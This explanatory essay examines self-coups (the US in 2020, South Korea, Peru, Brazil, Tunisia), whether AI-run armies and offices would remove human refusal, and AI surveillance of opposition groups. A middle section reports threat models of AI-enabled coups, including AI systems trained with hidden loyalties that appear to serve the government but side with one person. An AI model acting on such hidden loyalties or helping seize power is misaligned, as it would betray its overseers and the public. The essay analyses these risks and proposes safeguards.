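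Donald Trump first tried to overturn his 2020 election defeat through state officials, because they ran the election. On 2 January 2021 he phoned Georgia's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, and asked him to find 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin in the state. Raffensperger refused. Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House of Representatives, also refused when Trump's team asked him to help replace the state's electors.

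Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, drafted a letter to Georgia's leaders with the false claim that the department had serious concerns about the vote. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, refused to send it, and Trump considered replacing him with Clark. Before a White House meeting on 3 January, the department's senior officials spoke by phone, and nearly all agreed to resign if Trump replaced Rosen. Because they had agreed in advance, each knew what the others would do. Trump knew too, and he kept Rosen.

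That left the vice president, Mike Pence, who would preside when Congress counted the electoral votes on 6 January. Trump wanted him to reject some states' votes or send them back. Pence concluded that he had no power to do either. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and interrupted the count. When it resumed, 147 Republican members voted to reject the results of at least one state, but Congress confirmed Biden's victory early the next morning.

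Scholars disagree about whether to call this a self-coup. The University of Illinois's Cline Center, which keeps a register of coups, counts it as an attempt, as do writers in Asia Times. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) points out that it was unusual because the military played no part, and that the legislature was decisive both in this case and in South Korea.

Trump faced fewer legal consequences than the other three presidents. The House impeached him, but the Senate acquitted him. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023. The following year the Supreme Court ruled that he could not be prosecuted for his discussions with the Justice Department, and prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election. On his first day back in office he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. A 2022 law states that a vice president has no power to reject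 electoral votes. That makes it easier for the next vice president to refuse a president who asks for this, but people deciding whether to help a president now know that he might pardon them.

### How often self-coups succeed

These four attempts failed, but most self-coups by democratically elected leaders succeed. In Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 since 1945 in a dataset they helped to build. More than four out of five succeeded, compared with only about half of ordinary coup attempts. At most nine of the 46 failed, so South Korea, Peru and the United States account for at least a third of the failures.

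In Tunisia, a president recently succeeded in seizing power with soldiers' help. On 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing an emergency article of the constitution. The article did not allow him to suspend parliament, but the constitutional court that could have ruled against him did not exist because politicians had never agreed on its members. Soldiers surrounded the parliament building and refused to let the speaker in when he arrived in the middle of the night. Many Tunisians were tired of a quarrelling parliament and celebrated in the streets.

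The soldiers in Tunis and Seoul had similar jobs, but in Tunis there was no hostile crowd and no vote under way inside parliament. Saied then moved in stages. He began ruling by decree in September 2021, dissolved the council that oversaw judges the next February, and had a new constitution by that summer. After going along with one stage, soldiers and officials had less reason to expect others to refuse the next.

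News coverage can give the opposite impression, because failed attempts end in dramatic trials where the officers who refused to help can explain themselves, while a leader who succeeds controls the courts and the archives. A columnist wrote in the Otago Daily Times' *‘Self-coup’ bids inspired by Trump*, for example, that most elected presidents who try to become dictators fail.

One study does support the columnist. Pion-Berlin and colleagues recoded the Cline Center's data for 1951 to 2021 and found that only two of seven self-coups in presidential democracies had succeeded, along with both of the two in parliamentary democracies. The findings probably conflict because Pion-Berlin and colleagues define a self-coup more narrowly, requiring the leader to use or threaten force against another branch of government. Chin and Wright also include illegal attacks on elections and opposition leaders,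 which are common and which soldiers may have no chance to refuse. Nine cases are also too few for a reliable rate. Goldsmith, who combined eight datasets, found another 90 events that might count, so the success rate depends heavily on how a researcher defines a self-coup.

Both rates probably leave out some refusals. Bolsonaro's meetings with the commanders might have stayed secret if the police had not investigated him, and other presidents may have given up after a general privately refused. Of the 1,161 coup events of all kinds in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, 281 never got beyond a conspiracy. Officials may therefore prevent more self-coups than the data show, but an elected leader who openly attempts one has a good chance of succeeding.

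### Why people refused

Law and training gave officials and soldiers a reason to refuse and a way to explain their refusal. The Peruvian commanders cited the constitution, and Pence's lawyers told him he had no power to do what Trump asked. In South Korea, military lawyers objected to orders to copy the election commission's servers. Memories of May 1980 may have mattered as much as law there. Soldiers killed many protesters in the city of Gwangju that month while helping General Chun Doo-hwan take power, and OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) describes how ashamed soldiers felt afterwards. But many officers under Yoon, Bolsonaro and Saied did what they were asked even though their constitutions forbade it. Law seems to work best when it is simple and someone with authority states it quickly.

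Fear of prosecution is hard to separate from principle, because a general who was afraid of prison will usually say in court that he was defending the constitution. South Korean officers had reason to fear prosecution, since a court had convicted Chun in 1996 for seizing power. But that precedent did not deter everyone, because the commanders who worked most closely with Yoon also knew about it.

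Castillo probably fell so quickly because people doubted he would succeed, and that doubt strengthened their other reasons for refusing to help him. A Peruvian minister who believed in the constitution lost little by resigning from a government that was about to collapse. It is therefore hard to know how many of those who refused would still have done so if the leader had seemed certain to win. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior are better evidence of real resistance, because the navy had offered its support and the plot might have succeeded if the two men had joined.

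Crowds and cameras mattered most in Seoul. A crowd forces soldiers to choose between hurting people and failing in their task, though it can't stop trained soldiers who are willing to shoot. Live video means their families and future judges may see what they choose. In Washington the crowd supported the president and pressed officials to obey him, and in Tunis the crowd made obedience look popular.

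Foreign pressure had the clearest effect in Brazil. Throughout 2022, American officials told Brazil's government and generals to respect the election, and the United States recognised Lula's victory within hours. Brazilian officers value American training and equipment, so the pressure gave them more to lose by joining Bolsonaro. Foreign pressure did less elsewhere. GIGA describes the foreign response to Yoon as muted, both on the night he declared martial law, which he lifted after six hours, and during the months of crisis that followed. In 2023, after Saied's self-coup, the European Union signed an agreement offering his government money in return for help in stopping migrants. Goldsmith found that countries receiving more economic aid after a self-coup tended to be less likely to hold competitive elections, which suggests that donors often help the leader stay in power.

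| Reason for refusing | Does it depend on human beings in the chain of command? | Does it depend on foreign countries with leverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Law and training | Yes | No |
| Fear of prosecution | Yes | No |
| Doubt about success | Yes | Partly, if foreign opposition makes failure likelier |
| Crowds and cameras | Mostly, because soldiers must be unwilling to shoot | No |
| Foreign pressure | Partly, since sanctions can also hurt the leader directly | Yes |

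Foreign pressure would largely disappear if a country had decisive AI superiority. Losing that check would matter in a case like Brazil's, but it would have changed little in South Korea, Peru or the United States, where people inside the country stopped the president. The other four reasons could still apply without any foreign rivals, provided that the government still depended on people rather than machines to carry out its orders.

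### Slow seizures give people less to refuse

All four failed attempts required particular people to do something plainly unlawful within hours or weeks. This made refusal easier to coordinate, because everyone could see that the act was unlawful and guess that others saw it too. Executive aggrandizement seldom requires such an act. Viktor Orbán's party had the votes to change Hungary's constitution, so he never needed soldiers to storm parliament, and an official who refused to apply the new laws would have been breaking the law. Chin and Wright leave such cases out of their data on self-coups. For example, they don't count Bolivia, where the highest courts let Evo Morales run for another term in 2017, because the procedure was constitutional.

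A leader can also use lawful appointments to choose who will receive a later, unlawful order. From July 2024, members of South Korea's opposition objected to Yoon's choices for defence minister and senior commands. Some suspected that he was preparing for martial law, but the opposition could not block the appointments. Yoon's mistake may have been to act before he had replaced enough people in lower positions.

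Trump's second government has fewer people likely to refuse him than his first did. Clark, who had been willing to send the false letter to Georgia, returned to a senior post in the White House budget office in 2025. That February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, whose staff advise commanders on whether orders are legal, and said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. These changes do not show that Trump is planning another attempt to stay in office, and he could not replace most of the judges and state officials who ruled or acted against him in 2026. But because presidents are entitled to make such changes, nobody in the chain of command was given an unlawful order that they could refuse.

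## Would automated forces and offices remove the possibility of refusal?

A leader who fills important posts with loyal people still depends on them to carry out an unlawful order, and some may lose their nerve. AI systems doing the same jobs might obey every time. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that once AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, a very small group, or even one person, could use it to seize control of a country.

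### The case that machines would obey

Their main concern about a democratic government is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help, but a leader with such a workforce would not need them.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that a plan needs the help of n people, and that each would refuse with probability r, whatever the others did. The chance that all of them help is

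(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6% with 100 people but 60% with ten. The real figures would be different, because officers watch one another and a plan can often survive a few refusals. But a leader who needs fewer people can also choose them more carefully.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, because many people would press for military and government systems to follow the law. But they think a head of state could still get military robots to obey him, because he usually commands the armed forces and the demand would sound reasonable. In one of their scenarios, officials rush to replace soldiers with robots while tensions with a rival are rising. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the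 two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

The report also covers two dangers that do not require open loyalty to a leader. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, could give AI systems hidden loyalties, so that they appeared to serve the government but sided with that person when it mattered. A few executives and officials could also keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to out-plan and out-argue everyone who might stop them, even if the army was still human.

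Established democracies have rarely had military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That protection would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers. Svolik found that coups are rarer in older democracies. If soldiers' attitudes explain this, an old democracy that automated its army could lose much of the protection that came with its age. A plotter might not need a fully automated army, since Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

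This work's weakness is that it relies on scenarios. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" without estimating it, and concerns AI far more capable than any available when the work appeared in April 2025.

### How a president could control every office

Civilian offices may be easier to automate than armies. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI already available, or a few years away, could give an American president far more control over the executive branch. The branch has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Officials can delay an instruction, interpret it narrowly or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. In Rozenshtein's view, this practical difficulty has limited presidents more than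 the constitution has.

AI could help a president watch his officials. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them the chance to resign. Meta could not have prevented this, because anyone can download Llama and run it. DOGE later asked employees what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could search every email and memo for signs of disloyalty, and that federal employees have few privacy rights at work.

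A president could also have a model trained on his speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule against what he would probably want. Presidents normally have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but such a model would let a president apply his likely preferences to smaller issues too, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

Much of this might be legal. The Supreme Court increasingly favours the theory that the president must control the whole executive branch, and Rozenshtein thinks an AI system that applied the president's preferences everywhere would take this theory to its logical conclusion. Such a system would also have some democratic appeal, since officials who can obstruct an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful policy that people voted for.

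*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that if AI did officials' work, a new president could change the government's behaviour at once. Presidents now have to persuade or replace a great many officials first. The speed would also help a reformer undo a predecessor's abuses, so each election would matter more.

Even if officials keep their jobs, AI may make it harder for them to resist. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think and do. Governments are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. Leaders can then find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal, including those who delay orders or leak information. Nagawa wants democracies to update the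 laws that protect officials' independence.

Such monitoring would make many mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that any system for predicting threats must either raise false alarms or miss real threats, and that officials have reasons to manipulate what it measures. Suppose 1% of 2 million officials would leak or refuse, and a system classifies 95% of people correctly. It would flag 19,000 of the 20,000 resisters, but also 99,000 loyal officials, so only about one in six flagged officials would be a resister. A leader who needed competent staff could not dismiss everyone flagged. But a leader who mainly wanted to frighten officials might not mind the errors, because people who can't tell what the system will flag have a reason to keep quiet.

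### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The American government uses a lot of AI, but mostly to help people who could still refuse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the official inventory for April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. That total doesn't measure how much work AI does, since a chatbot that answers staff questions counts the same as a system that helps decide whom to investigate. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) that the most advanced AI had yet to fundamentally change how the executive branch works.

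The federal civilian workforce also shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, mostly through resignations and retirements. This left fewer people to object to an order, but it is not evidence that AI had taken over their work.

Rozenshtein reports that Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse military video and images, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. The US military has also used advanced AI in the conflict with Iran, but says humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

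The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that, according to an internal memo, the command is meant to begin operating by October 2027. It could put a growing share of the country's force under fewer people, though a single command for drones is not an automated army.

### Would machines still depend on people?

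Robots and data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and for now people provide nearly all of these. Technicians who opposed a leader could stop working, but a strike would take days or weeks to have an effect, and Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours. A strike would therefore be better at preventing a leader from keeping power than at preventing him from taking it. Technicians may also not know what a machine is about to do, so they may not know there is anything to refuse.

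This dependence might not last. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. If robots became skilled enough to repair other robots, a government could afford to use them.

Dependence on foreign suppliers could be a further check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Allies could then withhold components from a government that was abusing its power. But a country with decisive AI superiority might learn to make those components itself.

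Another objection is that armies are slow to trust new equipment, especially equipment that might shoot the wrong people. The Forethought report replies that competition between countries will push them to hurry, and that in a crisis they may deploy machines without proper safeguards. That is persuasive for the period of the AI race but much less so afterwards, because a country with no serious rival could safely keep its human soldiers. Its leaders might still prefer machines because they were cheaper or because they obeyed, and a lead lasting decades would give even a slow army time to change.

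### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

Automated forces and offices could still refuse illegal orders if their AI systems were designed to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, to obey the law. Such an agent would reject an illegal action even if it served the person giving the instructions (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). The proposal builds on the old legal principle that people who act for someone else must still obey the law. In a podcast for Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe calls the alternative "AI henchmen", which are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving AI agents any government power, governments should check that the agents obey the law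 even when told to break it.

Law-following AI could be better than people at refusing illegal orders. Human officers have to guess what their colleagues will do, but copies of the same AI model would tend to respond to the same order in the same way. They would also have no careers to protect. But if the model had a flaw, or if someone changed its training, all the copies would probably obey.

It is also hard to specify what following the law means when people disagree about the law. On the night Yoon declared martial law, a law-following system would have had to decide, before any court had ruled, whether the president could ban the National Assembly's activities. If it obeyed whoever held the highest office, it would have helped Yoon. If it relied on its own reading of the constitution, the army would have had to accept a machine's legal judgment over its commander's. A leader could also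 use AI to write legal arguments to persuade the system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but not at the speed and scale of AI.

A bigger limitation is that leaders often expand their power legally. In Hungary, law-following AI would have enforced the constitution that Viktor Orbán's party wrote. Such AI therefore protects better against a self-coup than against a government that changes the law first.

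Some developers publish rules for their models that go further than the law. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published a "constitution" for it in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This would cover some cases that a strict reading of the law would miss. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic stated that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

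A company can also rewrite its own rules, and anyone who controls a copy of a model can retrain it. The most important decision about whether machines will refuse an unlawful order may therefore come years earlier, when a few people choose how to train them. In a human army, thousands of soldiers decide for themselves when the order arrives.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over who sets the limits on military AI. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had been using versions of Claude built for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked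 Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a military supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

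Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate decision, made under a different law, to exclude Claude from the department's systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

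The dispute shows that a supplier's rules can do little once a government has the technology. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in its contracts. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department was using Claude.

Law-following AI would not have resolved the dispute either, because the department was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic objected that the law permits too much surveillance. A system that only obeyed the law would have done whatever the law allowed, including surveillance that legislators had never imagined.

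The case also suggests that a government may treat an AI's refusal as a fault. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but government lawyers later used the episode against the company in court. At a hearing in May 2026, appeals judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is sensible for a weapon that might fail in battle, but officials could also call a system unreliable for refusing unlawful orders, even if it was built to do so.

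The government has a good democratic argument. Voters elect the president and can remove him, but they have no such power over the head of an AI company, and Davidson and colleagues consider such executives a main source of danger. Even Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and the district court agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. The dispute is also not evidence that the department planned to spy on Americans or use fully autonomous weapons. The stronger conclusion is that neither a company nor the executive branch should alone set the limits on these uses, and Congress is the obvious body to write them into law.

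### Safeguards

The main proposals address different dangers, and each has a weakness:

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Hidden loyalties in one company's systems | The government can drop a supplier that sets limits |
| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties and weak rules | Auditors may lack access or have weaker AI |
| Limits on how many systems one person may command | Loyalty to one leader | A leader may get the limits removed |
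| Approval by Congress | Secret or partisan use by the executive | The president's party may control Congress |

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several companies, so that no single company could take control of all their weapons. These companies would also have to build on different underlying models, or one hidden flaw could affect them all. In the Anthropic dispute, however, Hegseth could threaten the company more easily because others were willing to take its place. Using several suppliers helps against a disloyal company but may strengthen a government that wants obedient machines. It may also be impossible if one project is far ahead of the rest.

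Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need access to a model's inner workings and training data. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others could check whether anyone had altered it. In a military programme, most of this would be secret. Rozenshtein therefore proposes an independent inspector general with technical staff and security clearance, but warns that the agencies under inspection might come to control the inspector. A president can also weaken a body like this, as Trump did in 2025 by dismissing three members of the privacy oversight board.

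One way to limit command over automated forces would be to keep the existing military hierarchy, with junior officers each controlling a small group of machines. A general or president who wanted to use thousands of them would then have to go through many people. Another way would be to require several senior officials to approve any large operation, and perhaps to let a court veto it. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

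Limits on command look like the best protection against an elected leader, because they keep people in a position to refuse orders and do not require a machine to interpret the constitution. Their main disadvantage is that orders take longer to carry out. This delay is serious against an equally strong enemy, but a country with decisive AI superiority could easily tolerate it.

**Approval by Congress.** LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests an approval process for government AI systems, loosely modelled on the Senate's approval of senior officials. Congress could then refuse a system that put the president's instructions above the law. Creating such a process might require a law, which a president could veto. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup, while leaders still don't know who would benefit from a lack of safeguards.

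## What does AI surveillance do to opposition in a democracy?

A government that has replaced reluctant officials with AI can still lose an election, but to beat it, its opponents have to recruit candidates, raise money, hold meetings and publicise what it is doing wrong. AI makes it much cheaper for the government to watch them do this.

### What AI adds to old data

Governments have long collected more information than their staff could read. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how the NSA set out to collect everything but could not analyse it all in time. London has cameras throughout the city, but almost nobody watches the recordings. This shortage of staff protected people's privacy even where the law did not.

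AI could end the shortage of analysts. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief by two civil liberties groups in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, argues that AI can analyze in moments what would take dozens of analysts weeks or months. Language models can also combine records in different formats, such as phone locations, browsing histories and social media posts, into a single account of someone's life.

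Suppose an analyst needs an hour to go through one person's records. Checking 10 million people once a year would take 5,000 analysts working full time. If AI could do each check for ten cents, the whole job would cost $1 million.

### From a protest photograph to a list of contacts

Suppose a federal agent photographs a woman at a protest, standing next to her car. The agent could find out a great deal about her without asking a judge:

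| Step | Method | Does the government need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph her | Any camera in a public place | No |
| Find her name | Compare her face with stored photographs | No federal law requires one |
| Find her address | Look up her car or driving licence, or buy the address from a data broker | No |
| Trace her car | Search a database of licence-plate sightings | Courts disagree |
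| Trace her phone | Demand location records from a technology company | Normally yes |
| Trace her phone | Buy location records from a data broker | Agencies say no |
| List her contacts | Read her public posts and see who follows her | No |
| Read her private messages | Demand them from the company that stores them | Yes, in an ordinary criminal case |

The two rows on tracing her phone show an odd feature of American law. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone locations from a telephone company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the Court extended this protection in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of the bank.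 The Court held by 6 to 3 that getting even two hours of a man's location history was a search.

But both cases involved records that the police had demanded. Data brokers collect similar records from ordinary phone apps and sell them. The ACLU and CDT report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought the locations of phones in the United States and lets its staff search them with only internal approval. Military customers have also bought data from a popular Muslim prayer app. The intelligence agencies have argued that the 2018 ruling does not cover purchases, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on this. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a warrant for such purchases, but it stalled in the Senate, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

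The law does more to protect the woman from arrest. A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity to a detective sued for arresting an innocent man solely because of a facial recognition match, as Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) reports. The Constitution also forbids officials to punish her for protesting, however they identified her. But to use that protection, she has to find out what they did and prove they did it because she protested.

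### What American agencies have deployed

Immigration enforcement is the best-documented example. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government databases. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that these databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected illegal immigrants. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* cites an internal document stating that people cannot decline a scan and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) will keep the scans for 15 years, even those of citizens. The department says its use of the data is strictly limited. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times.

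Other tools help agents choose whom to look for. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes an app, built by the data company Palantir, that puts possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. In March 2025, the State Department said it would use AI to find foreigners who appeared to support Hamas and revoke their visas. Freedom House's *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* notes that agencies can usually monitor public posts without the legal safeguards that apply to wiretaps. Most of the people targeted cannot vote, but they can speak, march and organise alongside people who can.

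Agents have also collected information about citizens who watch them work. In February 2026 two women in Maine sued, saying that agents had scanned their faces and threatened to put them on a domestic terrorism watchlist for observing immigration arrests. That month, ICE's acting director told Congress that no database was tracking American citizens, as OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports. But two ICE officials told Reuters that the agency had been compiling names, photographs and licence plates in an internal system, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*.

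The judge refused an emergency order in March because the request was too broad, though he thought the case raised serious constitutional issues. The women's lawyers then obtained some of the government's records. They say in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) that an agent entered another observer in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of the entry. They also say agents drove to observers' homes to intimidate them, and that a command centre encouraged this with the words "Take em home". This is one side's account, but a witness for the department testified that agents who lead observers home are acting within their authority. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* shows that the court had granted the women nothing by late August, and they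 asked for an injunction again on 2 October.

**Licence plates.** Many American police forces use Flock cameras, which record passing cars and let officers search the records. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma excluded evidence from such a search. A deputy had looked up a car, apparently just because it had Californian plates, and received a month of its movements, with more than 50 sightings in several states. In November a federal judge in Alabama rejected the Oklahoma judge's reasoning (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A California court has also dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches in San José (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*). Some towns have given up the cameras, including Menomonie, Wisconsin, whose council voted to cut them from its budget.

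The government has also combined databases to look for foreigners who vote illegally. A mistaken match can stop a citizen from voting or lead an agent to visit their home. In June 2026 a judge blocked the use of a revamped citizenship database to check voters because it could wrongly remove some voters from the rolls, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). Another judge struck down a Justice Department policy of comparing states' voter lists with immigration records, as Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports.

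DHS drew up lists of suspected illegal voters in August and told agents to prioritise questioning people in nine states about their eligibility. A whistleblower revealed details of the programme in September. On 21 October, 13 days before the midterms, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered a halt to the programme (*Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

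Courts have so far protected voting better than organising. Judges blocked all three of these voter programmes. But the observers in Maine were still waiting in October, and police in most places can still search licence-plate records without a warrant. One reason is that people often cannot prove the government watched them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show the government was intercepting their messages.

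### Facial recognition in Britain

British police use live facial recognition systems that compare every passing face in a crowd with a watchlist and alert an officer when one matches. In 2018 South Wales Police used such a system at a protest against an arms fair in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, a campaigner at the protest, sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. It found that their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

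The police then wrote tighter rules and kept using facial recognition. In November 2026, London's Metropolitan Police put it on 100 officers' phones in a trial. Crow's Nest reports that Merseyside Police will use live facial recognition cameras in Liverpool. Bridges won a public rule about who may be on a watchlist, which Americans mostly lack, but the technology still spread.

British police figures also suggest that the systems have become accurate. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported only ten false alerts. Fewer mistakes mean fewer wrongful arrests, and the United States has had at least 12 publicly known cases. But greater accuracy also makes the cameras more useful against a government's opponents.

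### Do people say less when they are watched?

The best evidence on this from democracies comes from June 2013, when people suddenly learned from Snowden's disclosures how much the American government could see. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the disclosures, depending on the method, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms across 11 countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell, but only by a few per cent.

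These results concern reading, and someone who avoids an article on car bombs might still join a political party. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested people's willingness to speak about politics. She reminded some of her 255 American participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would discuss American air strikes online. Among those who thought the monitoring was justified, the reminder made people less willing to speak if they believed most others disagreed with them. People who thought it was never justified did not react this way, so surveillance may silence committed opponents less than it silences those who broadly trust the government.

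No comparable measurements exist for the American deployments of 2025 and 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that residents stayed in their homes for weeks during the immigration operation in Minnesota. Agents used facial recognition throughout, but they also made about 4,000 arrests and used a lot of force, which would have kept people indoors even without any new technology.

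### What happened to protest in China

Most of the statistical evidence on surveillance and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined government purchasing contracts with reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside police control. Fine weather brought more protests, but the increase was smaller where the police had bought more facial recognition.

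This is a clever test, but its data on unrest come from news reports. If officials who buy cameras also get better at suppressing news, some of the protests missing from the data may have happened but gone unreported.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments arrested more political activists, spent more on security and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its enemies are has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest.

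Recorded protests in China, however, have continued to rise even as surveillance has increased, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water, because censorship does not remove those problems. Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that heavy surveillance may reduce trust in the government and so cause some of the discontent it is meant to control.

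An older case, communist Poland, supports that suggestion. Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski (2022) studied secret police files and found that communities under more surveillance committed less sabotage but organised more protests. The surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show openly which side they were on.

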